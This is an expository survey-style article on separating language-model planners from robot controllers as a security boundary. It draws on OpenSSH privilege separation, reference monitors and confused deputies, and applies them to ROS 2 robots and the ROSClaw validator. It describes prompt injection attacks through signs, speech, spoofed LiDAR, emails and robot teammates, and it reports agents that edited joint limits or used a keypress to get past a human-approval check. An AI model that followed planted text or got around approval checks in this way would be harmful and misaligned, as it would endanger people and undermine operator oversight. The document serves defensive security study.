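# Separating language-model planners from robot controllers as a security boundary

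## The robot stack and the security ideas behind the boundary

A robot's planner decides what the machine should do next, and its controller drives the motors to do it. Since the early 2020s, many laboratories and companies have used large language models as planners. A person types or speaks a request in ordinary language, the model turns it into a sequence of actions, often using camera images as well, and conventional software carries out the sequence. Nobody has to write control code for each new task, but text, speech and images from almost anywhere can influence a machine heavy enough to hurt someone.

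Engineers split the planner from the controller because a large language model is far too slow to control a motor. Security researchers also treat the split as a security boundary, with the planner on the untrusted side. The planner may propose anything, but a smaller, better understood component determines which proposals reach the motors. The main ideas behind this boundary are older than language models, and several come from the shared computers of the 1970s.

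### From a request to a motor

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a typical stack as having at least four layers. A user interface passes the request to the planner as text. The planner, a language model or a vision-language model, returns a plan. An action translator converts each step of the plan into something the robot can execute, and a low-level controller produces the motion. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey by Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), lists the translator's usual outputs as calls to named software functions, short Python scripts, or primitive motor commands. After each action, the planner receives sensor observations of the result and may revise the plan.

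The messages passed between layers become more restricted further down the stack. Free text can express anything, a function call such as "navigate to this room" has a fixed name and a few parameters, and a motor command is a number. A checker can therefore apply much more exact rules to a function call than to a paragraph of English.

The layers also run at very different rates. A planner runs once per request and again when feedback calls for a new plan, and a single run may take seconds. The translator runs once per step. A motor controller runs all the time, typically correcting its output hundreds of times a second or more. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, warn that large models may be too slow to supervise high-frequency control, so whatever checks individual motor commands has to be small and quick, while a check on whole plans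 can afford to think for longer. (Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which maps images and an instruction directly to movement and may leave no readable plan to check.)

Chepuri and Srivastava list a different way each interface can fail: the request may be ambiguous, the planner may follow an instruction that an attacker planted, the translator may map a vague step to an overly powerful function, and the controller may execute a valid command at the wrong moment.

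Their motivating example is a hospital delivery robot. An operator sends it to take one package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The mission allows the robot to drive through the public corridor, carry that package and use its obstacle sensors, but not to enter private offices, record video, swap the package or deliver to any other station. On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and all deliveries should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or malicious. The planner treats it as a mission update and makes a new plan, and the robot drives to Station 103 without hitting anything or breaking a speed limit.

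The planner had no dependable way to distinguish the operator's instruction from text on a piece of paper. Nobody had touched the robot's software, and the camera worked correctly.

### Privilege separation

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) addressed a similar problem in OpenSSH, free software for logging in to remote computers. The OpenSSH server gave each incoming connection its own process, which ran with superuser rights because a few of its tasks needed them, such as signing with the machine's private key or opening a terminal for the user. The same process also parsed all the data that strangers on the internet sent it, so one exploitable bug in the parsing code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

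Provos and colleagues split the process in two. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused user identity, and its file system access is limited to an empty, read-only directory. A privileged parent, the monitor, keeps the superuser rights. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor over a local socket, and the monitor checks it against a table of currently permitted requests.

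The table changes as the login proceeds. At the start, the child may request only a signature and the parameters for a cryptographic key exchange. Once the key exchange has finished, it may only ask the monitor to look up the user's name. Password and key checks become available after that. The monitor terminates if the child makes any request outside the table. The requests are also narrow, so the child can obtain a signature but never the private key that produces it.

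The security analysis assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of the unprivileged child, so the main concern is the size of the privileged part. The unprivileged side holds 68 percent of the code, which totals about 26,000 lines including libraries, so Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future bugs would not lead to superuser access. That estimate makes the large assumption that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Past bugs are better evidence. An integer overflow in a packet-processing function and a flaw in the zlib compression library had both exposed servers to takeover by people who had not logged in, and both were in code that now ran without privileges. The split also limited the damage from flaws that nobody knew about when the team built it.

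OpenSSH's developers are still extending the design. In 2025, *release 10.0* moved the login code into a separate program. In 2026, *release 10.4* tightened the validation of data sent between the separated processes, because an attacker who had compromised a child process would target that channel next.

On the delivery robot, the planner corresponds to the child because it reads strangers' text. The monitor is a small component between the planner and the controller, and only the controller has the authority to move the robot. The monitor's table could change with the stage of the errand, allowing requests to drive to Pharmacy Desk A before pickup and to Station 101 afterward. Station 103 is never in the table, so no notice can send the robot there, however the planner interprets it.

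After a successful login, OpenSSH's child process runs with all the rights of the user who logged in, so an attacker who takes it over can do whatever that user could. Similarly, an attacker who controls the planner can misuse anything the current mission allows.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles that remain the standard guidance on limiting and checking what a component can do. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user has only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from errors as well as attacks. A robot that carries medicine does not need to record video, so its planner should not have a recording function to call.

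A second principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse anything that isn't explicitly permitted. Suppose the hospital lists the rooms the robot may enter and forgets one. The robot refuses to go there, somebody complains, and the hospital fixes the list. If the hospital instead lists forbidden rooms and forgets one, the robot can enter it, and the mistake might go unnoticed for a year.

Complete mediation is the demand that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder drew some uncomfortable consequences from it. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. And designers should be suspicious of any scheme that speeds things up by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A permission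 that was valid when the robot left the pharmacy may have lapsed by the time it reaches the ward. (Their list also contains a "separation of privilege", which despite the name is a different idea from the OpenSSH design: it means a lock that needs two keys, held by different people.)

Three years earlier Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had described the component that does the checking. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel took it for granted that one of them might be malicious and able to run any program. Its proposal was the reference monitor, which validates every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of authorized references. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

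- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough that analysis and testing can cover it completely.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. The operating system did not qualify as the checking mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

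Anderson's treatment of exceptions matters most for robots. Programs that can skip the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements. A delivery robot may have a maintenance port, a remote-control app, or another program that can send speed commands straight to the wheels. Each is a path around the monitor, and everything on that path joins the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Anderson also requires the monitor to be small enough to test completely. A second language model that reviews the first one's plans may catch many problems, but it cannot be a reference monitor in Anderson's sense because nobody can test its behavior completely.

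Anderson also wrote that the "tiger teams" the military hired to break into computers could reveal flaws, but that when a team failed, the only safe conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. The same caution applies to a robot defense that blocks every attack in a trial.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The story shows how someone can turn a bug-free program against its owner.

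Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so the compiler wrote them to its own file in SYSX. To allow this, the administrators gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records.

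A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. Having the compiler reject file names in other people's directories would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting names in SYSX would have blocked some users with legitimate access to it, and the programmers had written the code before that directory name existed. Rejecting the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have had to change the compiler each time a new one appeared. Tymshare then added a system call that let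 a program specify which of its two authorities it was using. This worked until some applications needed more than two. The rules for opening a file took fourteen logical operators the last time Hardy wrote them down.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own license, with no way to keep them apart. Security engineers now call the license a case of ambient authority because it applied to everything the compiler did, regardless of whose request it was serving. The compiler was a "confused deputy" in that it acted for others without distinguishing whose authority it was using.

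Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by software engineers, tentatively traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In Hardy's version, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it a capability for the debugging output file instead of typing a file name. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging text through the second. An ordinary user can no longer destroy the billing records by naming the billing file, because that would require a capability for the file, which the user doesn't have.

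A capability removes the confusion by combining a resource's name with the right to use it, so whoever supplies the name must also supply the authority. Under the old scheme, the user supplied a name and the operating system looked up the authority separately, so the name could come from one master and the authority from the other.

Without capabilities, the delivery robot has the same problem as the compiler. It can drive to any room on its map, which is ambient authority much like the license for SYSX. The operator and the notice both supply room names, which reach the planner as text, and the translator accepts either name because the robot as a whole is allowed to go to both rooms. With capabilities, the operator's interface would issue a token for delivery to Station 101, and the translator would accept tokens instead of room names. Anyone could still post a notice that says "Station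 103", but doing so would not produce a token for delivery there.

A deputy that holds several capabilities can still confuse them. A robot with two packages and valid tokens for both stations could deliver each package to the wrong station unless each token specifies both the package and its destination. Someone has to decide how much each token covers, and that choice determines how much harm a hostile planner can do with it.

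Language models make poor deputies for another reason. Hardy's compiler at least kept its own statistics and the user's debugging text apart in its code. A language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next piece of text, according to remarks by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in content that a model reads, exploits this, and the NCSC doubts that anyone will ever eliminate it completely.

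### Who the attacker may be

Liu and colleagues survey 58 published records of attacks on robots up to August 2026, sorting the attacks by the first trust boundary the attacker crosses. A hospital would mostly have to plan for five kinds of attacker. A record can count under more than one category, and the counts show how much attention researchers have given to these attacks, not how often they happen.

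| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | At the hospital | Records (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The channel that carries the current task | Someone with a stolen login requests a harmful errand | 15 |
| Bystander | Text and objects in the camera's view | A visitor tapes up a false notice | 10 |
| Document author | Files, stored memory and tool results that the model reads as background | Someone edits a delivery schedule that the planner retrieves | 2 |
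| Network intruder | Messages between components, login credentials, cloud services | Someone on the wireless network alters a plan in transit | 6 |
| Supplier | Training data, model weights, third-party components | A vendor ships a planner with a hidden trigger | 16 |

The bystander needs no technical skill or computer access, and filtering for malicious language helps little because a sentence about a closed nursing station contains none. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as one of semantic authority. The robot needs a rule about what a sign may change, as well as the ability to work out what the sign means. Attackers can also corrupt the sensor signal itself, which is a separate problem. A malicious supplier is the hardest attacker to detect, because a well-made hidden trigger preserves good behavior on ordinary tasks, and a planner that passes every acceptance test may still contain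 one.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) traces such attacks through one design, a ground robot connected to a nearby "edge" server and a language model in the cloud. The design has two trust boundaries. The first encloses the server, which holds the user interface, the software that assembles prompts, the image-processing software and an orchestrator that turns plans into commands. The second encloses the robot, with its sensors, onboard computer and controller. The user, the cloud model, a fixed camera in the workspace, external data services and the physical surroundings are outside both boundaries. Data crosses the boundaries at six places: between user and server, server and cloud model, fixed camera and server, external services and the planning pipeline, server and robot, and robot and surroundings.

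One of their three attack chains closely resembles the false notice. An attacker places text where the fixed camera will capture it. The image goes to the server, where software turns it into a written description of the scene that includes the attacker's text. The prompt builder adds that description to the cloud model's prompt. The model returns a plan that follows the planted text, the orchestrator converts the plan into commands, and the robot carries them out. The same text can also enter through the robot's own camera, as on the hospital errand.

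Nagaraja and colleagues single out the step where the vision system's output becomes part of the text that the planner works from. An attack that would make an ordinary vision system mislabel an object can here rewrite the whole plan. Their analysis is theoretical and builds on attacks that others have demonstrated; they have not run the chain on a physical robot. The analysis does show where a check is missing, because the orchestrator tests only whether a plan is well formed before sending it on.

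They also treat the cloud model as an "untrusted advisor" throughout, and Chepuri and Srivastava go further and let the planner be fully adversarial. The case for assuming this, even of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, is that the monitor cannot distinguish an attacker's proposal from a legitimate one by its origin. Four of the attackers in the table can work through the planner's inputs or weights, and the network intruder can replace its output in transit. A designer who assumes the worst does not have to guess which route the attacker took or how much the attacker knew about the model. The NCSC reasons similarly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), equating the impact of an injection with the worst that could follow from giving an attacker direct access to the model's tools. It recommends safeguards that contain no language model and constrain what the system can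 do.

One drawback of assuming an adversarial planner is that the design gives no credit to the model's refusals, which do reduce the number of bad proposals. The assumption also covers only the planner, not an intruder who takes over the monitor or the controller. Nagaraja and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who start with privileged access to the machines.

### Safe, authorized and still working

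According to Nagaraja and colleagues, the orchestrator in the edge-cloud design does not check whether speeds and waypoints stay within safe limits or whether an action belongs to the mission. Chepuri and Srivastava formally define each test. A safety policy S assigns S(s, a) = 1 when action a is safe in state s of the robot and its surroundings. A mission M defines a set Π_M(s, t) of the actions that M authorizes in state s at time t. A sequence of actions is safe if every action passes the first test, and authorized if every action passes the second.

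An action can be safe but unauthorized, such as driving to Station 103, or authorized but unsafe, such as driving to Station 101 along a corridor where a patient has just fallen. A safety gate that checks for collisions but not against the mission will allow the first, and even a perfect record of what the operator approved will not prevent the second.

A robot that never moves satisfies both definitions because it takes no bad actions, but it also fails to deliver the medicine. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore measure useful task completion separately, so that a defense cannot look secure just by stopping the robot. Saltzer and Schroeder had already counted denial of use as a security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information.

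The OpenSSH design's response to a forbidden request is poorly suited to a delivery robot. Provos and colleagues left denial of service out of scope, which was reasonable because when the monitor terminates after a forbidden request, the attacker usually loses only their own connection. If a delivery robot's monitor shuts down at the first forbidden request, anyone who can put up a notice can stop the robot in the corridor and leave the nurse at Station 101 waiting.

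## Prompt injection through a robot's sensors (RIPA)

Chepuri and Srivastava used the false notice on the hospital robot's route as a hypothetical example to explain a risk. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested a simpler version in simulation, with a robot that reads labels and drives to one of two zones. Dorzhiev attacked the robot through text, speech and range readings, then tried to filter out the hostile text.

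### From a label to the wheels

The robot is a TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled research machine, running in the Gazebo simulator. Its software uses ROS 2, a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages on named topics. A label moves the wheels in five steps:

1. The camera produces an image of the label.
2. A text-recognition node extracts the words and publishes them on a topic called /object_label.
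3. A planning node copies the words into a prompt as the user's message and sends it to a language model.
4. The model replies with an action label, such as the one for "move to zone A".
5. Ordinary code converts the action label into a velocity and publishes it on /cmd_vel, the topic that drives the wheels.

The model can only pick from a short list of actions and cannot choose a speed or write code, so the worst an attacker can do with a label is send the robot to the wrong zone.

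In the third step, the text enters the user's message and the model starts treating it as a request. Until then, it is an observation about an object in front of the camera. The message doesn't record who printed the text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls this problem "trust boundary confusion".

The planning node has permission to publish on /cmd_vel, but the person who printed the label does not. When the node acts on the label, it uses its own permission on that person's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

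Dorzhiev's robot is worse off than the compiler because its legitimate orders also come from labels, and it has no separate operator whose instructions could outrank the printed text. Anyone able to swap the label could print a plain order to go to zone B, without any injection. The experiment therefore tests a fairly narrow question, whether the robot follows a hostile instruction over a legitimate one on the same label.

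### Which texts worked

Dorzhiev wrote three hostile labels. The first openly told the model to drop its earlier instruction. The second used its layout to imitate a system message, and the third imitated the formatting that chat models use internally to mark instructions. Five models each processed every label 100 times, at the setting that makes output as repeatable as possible. An attack counted as successful if the robot set off for zone B instead of zone A.

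| Planner | Parameters | Open override | Imitation system message | Imitation chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (about 13 billion active at a time) | 99% | 93% | 61% |

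The attacks' success did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter one did equally badly, while two models between them in size ignored the open override every time but followed both labels that relied on formatting. Dorzhiev suspects that training taught those two to resist certain phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, but did not test this. The models also differ in family, training and, in DeepSeek's case, hosting company, so the results show that size alone doesn't protect a planner, but they don't identify what does.

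Because a hundred runs of one fixed text mostly repeat the same calculation, a score of 0 or 100 percent is good evidence about that text on that model but rather weak evidence about the next text an attacker might try. DeepSeek's 61 percent also needs correcting because 15 of the runs timed out and counted as failed attacks, so the model resisted the label in at most 24 runs.

Dorzhiev generated the label images digitally and did only limited work with a real camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) also tested printed signs on a physical robot. Its software searches for a combination of wording and colors that works across many views of a scene, without access to the model's internals. Against GPT-4o, the signs steered a drone toward a crowded rooftop in 73 percent of test images, made a driving system choose the wrong maneuver in 82 percent, and led a tracking system to the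 wrong car in 92 percent. The rates barely changed on images the search had not used.

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues parked one small robotic vehicle in front of another and photographed the scene from the rear vehicle's camera. GPT-4o commanded the rear vehicle to move forward in 87.76 percent of cases with a sign on the blocking vehicle, 92.5 percent with the sign off to the side, and 4.28 percent with no sign. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rates were 54, 42 and 17 percent, respectively. One of GPT-4o's explanations included the risk of hitting something if the vehicle moved, but then gave the sign as a reason to think moving was safe.

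Attacks on robot arms have succeeded less often, and their success has depended more on phrasing. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed printed notes on a table where an arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into colored baskets. In each of 5,670 trials, a model received an overhead photograph and the operator's order and returned a plan, but no arm carried it out. Notes succeeded in 27.0 percent of attack trials on GPT-4o, 29.4 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent on Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never changed the outcome. The rates may be so far below RIPA's partly because the model received the operator's order separately from the note.

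Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked. Notes that claimed the authority of a system, an operator or a safety rule worked in 57 to 80 percent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator phrased the order. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the operator had stated one, so a more explicit order made this attack possible.

In 99.9 percent of successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. Gemini mentioned the note in 52.1 percent of trials, GPT-4o in 35.1 percent and Qwen in 24.2 percent. GPT-4o followed 76.7 percent of the notes it mentioned, Gemini 56.4 percent and Qwen 20.7 percent. Qwen's overall rate was low because it mentioned notes less often and also followed a smaller share of those it mentioned.

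In RIPA, speech transcripts go out on the same topic as printed text. Dorzhiev turned the three hostile texts into synthetic speech, transcribed each recording once with the Whisper speech recognizer, and ran every transcript 30 times on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two of the attacks succeeded in every run. The third, which imitated chat formatting, succeeded in 29 runs and timed out in one. Whisper had garbled that formatting almost completely, with a word error rate of 91.7 percent, yet the attack succeeded more often than the intact text had on the same model. The transcript still contained the order to go to zone B, which was apparently enough for the attack to work. The recordings were supplied as clean files, so the test gives little evidence about whether a voice across a noisy ward would have the same effect.

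### Filtering the text

Dorzhiev put a two-stage filter between the text and the planner. The first stage uses rules to block any message that names both zones and to send messages with listed phrases or suspicious layouts to the second stage. It marks all other messages clean and passes them straight to the planner. In the second stage, a language model, Llama-3-8B, judges whether the message is safe or malicious, and an error counts as malicious. When the same model was used as a planner, it had followed two of the three hostile labels every time.

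The filter stopped every attack of the known kinds and let all 20 harmless orders through. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised texts, using synonyms, altered spelling, false authority and plausible workplace stories, and ran each 30 times. Of those 570 attempts, 58 got through and sent the robot to zone B. The first stage, which checks text against a list of words, had marked all 58 as clean, so they never reached the judge.

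The overall rate of 10.2 percent understates the chance of success for an attacker who finds a text that works, because the attacker will use it every time. Two texts produced all 58 successes, one working in 30 of 30 attempts and the other in 28. Three more texts also got past the filter, but the planner, Llama-3.3-70B, did not follow them. A designer who assumes an adversarial planner cannot rely on it to ignore such texts, and would count 5 of the 19 texts as getting past the filter.

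The text that always worked named only zone B and used wording that was not on the phrase list. It reads much like an ordinary order to go there. A longer list would catch this wording, but no list can distinguish an attacker's order to visit zone B from a legitimate one, because the difference is who gave the order.

The rule against naming both zones accounted for much of what the filter blocked, including every workplace story. It suits a robot whose orders name one destination. The hospital errand names a pharmacy desk and a nurse station, so a similar rule there would block the real order, which is itself a hazard.

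David C, the NCSC official who wrote the agency's warning on prompt injection, advises being especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase them endlessly. Dorzhiev proposes a third stage that would compare a message's meaning with known attacks, but has not tested it. Presumably it would catch more paraphrases but have the same trouble with an ordinary order from an unauthorized person.

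Samarakoon and colleagues tried three other defenses on their sorting task:

| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ask the model again whether the plan fits the order | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Paint over all text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

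Painting over the text works because the hostile instruction never reaches the planner, but it also removes shelf numbers, medicine labels and the sign on the door of Station 101. The sorting task needed none of these, so the defense achieved its perfect score without hurting task performance. A delivery robot would need to read labels without following instructions written on them, which requires tracking the text's provenance.

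### False range data and the open network

Dorzhiev's remaining attack contains no hostile sentence and reaches the model through LiDAR, a laser range-finder that measures distances all around the robot. In RIPA, a node groups 360 readings into eight sectors and describes each sector in words as clear or close. The planning node inserts this description into the system prompt, the part of the prompt that normally holds the developer's instructions, and the model chooses whether to go forward, turn or stop. The text filter checks only the user's message, not the description.

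The attacker in this test already has access to the robot's internal network and publishes false range data on the /scan topic. Dorzhiev tried three patterns of false data on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30 times each. A false obstacle straight ahead made the robot turn left. False obstacles on all sides made it stop, as did false obstacles everywhere except straight ahead. The attack succeeded in all 90 runs.

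In the first two patterns, the model responded sensibly to the readings, and conventional obstacle avoidance would probably have turned or stopped as well. Only the last pattern exposes a flaw in the planner's judgment, because the readings showed a clear path ahead. Dorzhiev describes the perfect score as expected and takes it as evidence that nothing in the system compares the range data with another sensor or with earlier readings. The test also had no live simulator readings to compete with the false ones.

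Dorzhiev raises the more serious objection that, on an unsecured ROS 2 network, an attacker who can publish on /scan can also publish on /cmd_vel and drive the wheels directly. The false readings therefore give the attacker no new control over the robot. They do help conceal the attack, because the resulting commands come from the legitimate planner, match the recorded obstacles and look normal to a monitor that watches only /cmd_vel.

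So the LiDAR result doesn't show much about how easily someone could take over the robot in the experiment. It matters more when an attacker can write to /scan but not to /cmd_vel, for example after taking over the LiDAR's driver on a robot whose network restricts who can publish to each topic. On such a robot, giving the planner false LiDAR data may be the attacker's only way to control the wheels.

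### What topic permissions can check

ROS 2 can impose that restriction. It sends messages through a standard called DDS. By default, any program that can reach the network may join in, as *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) explains. The SROS2 tools turn on DDS's security features, three of which are described in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019). Authentication requires each participant to prove its identity with a certificate from an authority the others trust. Encryption and signing protect messages in transit. Access control gives each participant a signed permissions file, which can list which topics it may read and which it may write.

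*ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019) describes how developers write these permissions as a general policy, which software converts into permissions for individual nodes. In RIPA, a policy could allow only the LiDAR driver to write to /scan and only the planning node to write to /cmd_vel. This would stop an intruder on the network from faking range data or driving the wheels.

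The printed label would still work. The camera, text-recognition and planning nodes are all genuine, so their messages carry valid signatures. The planning node also has permission to write to /cmd_vel because its job is to drive the robot. That permission covers the whole topic, so a command toward zone B is as valid as one toward zone A. Access control verifies which program sent a command, but it has no information about the mission, the speed limit, the person in the corridor or where the instruction behind the command came from.

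SROS2 could do more for a robot that also has a monitor. If only the monitor may write to /cmd_vel, the planner has to send its proposals to the monitor first, and a stray program cannot bypass the check. This would largely meet Anderson's requirement that the check always take place. The monitor and the planner would have to run as separate processes because nodes that share a process also share a set of permissions, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out.

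Setting the right permissions takes work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues secured the navigation software of a TurtleBot3, the same family of robot as in RIPA. Their tool drafted a policy by recording which topics the running nodes used at one instant, so it could miss brief requests. They recommend running the robot repeatedly to find what the draft wrongly forbids. Where names change during operation, developers may have to use wildcards, which allow more than the job needs.

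ROS 2 security is disabled by default, according to the official documentation, even on a robot that has all the necessary files. When it is enabled, a misconfigured participant still starts without protection unless the operator has also selected strict enforcement. Fazzari notes that protected participants won't communicate with it, but if every node on the robot is misconfigured in the same way, they will all communicate without protection. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that many ROS 2 systems are only partly secured while their developers believe otherwise. It also describes a flaw that Deng and colleagues found in SROS2 in 2022, which let a compromised node keep its access after an administrator had revoked its certificate. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about this kind of remembered permission.

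### Hostile text from trusted components

A signed message can carry an attacker's text whether the text comes from a camera, a driver, an email program or another robot. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested such attacks on much newer models than the sign studies used. They connected GPT-6-Astra, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6.1-Terra to a simulated robot arm through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can also read email, edit files and run programs. The hostile text arrived in emails, supposed vendor updates and the output of the robot's own driver. The attacks succeeded in 81.8 to 90.9 percent of cases, and no model refused or asked for confirmation.

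Those percentages represent nine or ten successes in only eleven cases. The physical trials covered other kinds of task, so the injections were shown to work only in simulation. Sun and Zhang did not test printed signs, and their results do not show whether the newest models would follow instructions in a note on a table.

Some of the attacks targeted the boundary between planner and controller. In one, an email led the agent to change a joint's permitted rotation in the robot's configuration file from 320 degrees to 40. The arm lost most of its reach and would have kept the new limit in later tasks. A planner that can edit the controller's limits isn't usefully separated from the controller. In another attack, the arm pressed the Enter key on a computer where a dialog was open to install malicious software. The agent's software would have required a person's approval for that installation,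 but the physical keypress bypassed the check.

Hostile text in one robot's observations can also affect the robots working with it. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini planned for a whole team, with every robot's observations in one prompt. They planted hostile text in the observations of the first robot listed. The second robot, whose observations were clean, carried out hostile actions in all five runs. In a team of three, each clean teammate did so in three of five runs. In 13 of 30 attacked team runs, the robots both achieved the attacker's goal and finished their assigned task, so a supervisor who checked only the task would have missed the attack.

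Hostile text planted in the last listed robot's observations never affected the robots before it. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because the model has already written the earlier robots' actions when it reaches the text. That seems doubtful, since by their own account the model reads all the observations in a single prompt before writing any action. In their logs, the model tended to assign the hostile work to robots later in the list, which may explain the result instead.

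When each robot made its own call to the model, the share of runs in which the clean teammate misbehaved fell from 60 percent to zero in a fresh comparison. But the robots still shared a memory, and a more carefully written text reached the teammate through it. The text entered the shared memory in all five runs and led to a hostile action in one. The exact rates mean little because the tests used only five runs per condition, one model and one simulated kitchen, but they do show that injected text can reach a teammate through shared memory.

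Robots with separate planners can spread an attack to each other through ordinary conversation. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an attacker talk to one robot in a team and measured the spread to the others on a scale from 0 to 1. It reached 0.90 in the strongest case, and the quickest attack compromised every robot in 3.0 rounds. In their hospital scenario, the robots entered private areas and switched on their cameras. SROS2 would have authenticated each message, because each one came from a member of the team. Huang, Liu and colleagues recommend that designers assume by default that any robot in a team may be hostile. Under that assumption, a robot needs to check a teammate's message as it would check text it reads on a sign.

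## Allowlists between a language agent and ROS 2 (ROSClaw)

Filtering a planner's input fails when a hostile sentence looks like an ordinary order, so other designs check the planner's output. In the simplest one, a program outside the model intercepts each command and passes it on only if it calls a listed function with values inside set limits. The check is the same whatever text led the model to propose the command.

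*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) puts this kind of boundary between ROS 2 and OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks by calling software tools.

### From a proposed call to the robot

ROSClaw gives the model eight tools, which let it publish on a topic, read a topic, call a service, start an action (a longer job, such as driving to a point), read a parameter, change a parameter, list what is on the robot's network, and take a camera image.

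When the model proposes a call, a hook in OpenClaw passes it to ROSClaw's validator before execution. The validator checks the tool, and the topic, service or action it would use, against an allowlist for that robot. For a velocity command, it also checks the speeds against fixed limits, which on the TurtleBot3 are 1.0 meter per second and 1.5 radians per second. Approved calls go on to ROS 2, while blocked calls return to the model with a structured reason so it can make a new plan.

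The validator records both kinds in an append-only log, along with what the model had observed, the reason for the decision and the result. A separate emergency stop halts the robot regardless of what the model is doing.

When ROSClaw blocks a command, it sends the model the reason and keeps running, so the task can continue after one bad proposal. But some models kept resending the same blocked command, which accounted for 19 percent of failures on ordinary tasks. ROSClaw does not yet limit retries, so a robot can still get stuck this way.

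### What a speed limit leaves open

A discovery program regularly scans the robot's network for topics, services and actions, and ROSClaw adds the resulting list to the model's prompt. This made it quick to move the software from a wheeled robot to a four-legged one and a humanoid. But a scan also finds functions that nobody meant the model to use. If the model were allowed to call everything on the list, anyone who installed a new program on the robot would also be expanding what the model could do, probably without realizing it. Cardenas and colleagues therefore treat the discovered list as information only. A separate allowlist determines what the model may call, and the validator rejects anything missing from it.

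If ROSClaw only limited speed on /cmd_vel, a hostile planner could publish on another topic that also moves the robot, call a service or start an action that nobody had reviewed, or change a parameter and then send a command that looks normal. The TurtleBot3's allowlist blocks all three. It permits only velocity commands on /cmd_vel, navigation goals through the /navigate_to_pose action, and sensor readings, and it turns off service calls and parameter writes.

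Parameter writes matter because ROSClaw's speed limit covers only the velocity commands the model sends directly. When the model sends a navigation goal, the robot's navigation software, Nav2, sets the speeds, and ROSClaw checks only that the model is allowed to use that action. A model that could change Nav2's parameters could therefore raise the robot's top speed without sending a fast velocity command.

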